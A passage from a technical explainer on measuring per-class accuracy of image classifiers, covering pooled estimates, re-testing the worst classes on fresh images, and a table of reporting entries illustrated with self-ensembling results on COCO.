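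Pooling makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it is risky for the classes that matter most here. A class with no correct answers out of 50 gets an estimate of 11%, although the upper limit of its Clopper–Pearson interval is 7%. Pooling treats extreme scores as partly luck, but a class's true accuracy can be near zero if, for example, the generator draws only butterflies for a breed of dog. Pooled estimates are therefore better for ranking ordinary classes than for judging apparent failures.

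The most reliable remedy is to select the worst classes with one set of test images and measure their accuracy on a new set, so the luck that put a class on the list does not affect its new score. Testing the ten lowest classes with 200 new photographs each requires 2,000 labeled photographs, compared with 200,000 for all 1,000 classes. If new photographs are unavailable, half of the existing test set can be used to select the classes and the other half to measure them, but the confidence intervals will be wider.

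New photographs can differ from the old ones, though. Mania and Sra cite an attempt to repeat the collection of ImageNet's test set, in which networks scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs. If the new photographs are harder, a class that first scored low by chance may score low again for that reason. Also collecting new photographs for a few ordinary classes would show whether accuracy has dropped generally.

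### What to report

A useful report lets readers apply the results to their own mix of classes, find the failures and judge how certain the results are. The right-hand column of the table shows the entries for self-ensembling on COCO. These come from Peng and colleagues, except for the results on repeated training runs, which come from French and colleagues. A dash means that Peng and colleagues do not give the figure.

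| Entry | What it reveals | Self-ensembling on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy and the size of each class | How often the network is right on this mix of classes | 82%, with 2,100 knives and 10,400 cars |
| Mean per-class accuracy | Accuracy when all classes count equally | 85.5% |
| Recall of each class, with a 95% interval | Which classes fail, and which have too few images to judge | Truck 54% ± 1.3, car 64% ± 0.9 |
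| Fifth percentile of recall, for hundreds of classes | How bad the weakest classes are as a group | Too few classes |
| Recall of a real-trained reference | Whether a class is hard in any case | Truck 65%, car 86% (AlexNet) |
| Standard deviation over training runs | Whether a result is repeatable | Car 4.5 points, truck 2.4, mean 0.2 |
| Precision of each class | Whether a class with high recall absorbs others | – |
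| Wrong answers for each failing class, with their confidence | Whether errors are confident and go to one class, or are scattered | – |
| Accuracy by object size or other condition | Failures that affect only part of a class | Lower mean when small crops are included |
| Labels from the target used for tuning | Whether someone without such labels could expect the same result | COCO labels were available |
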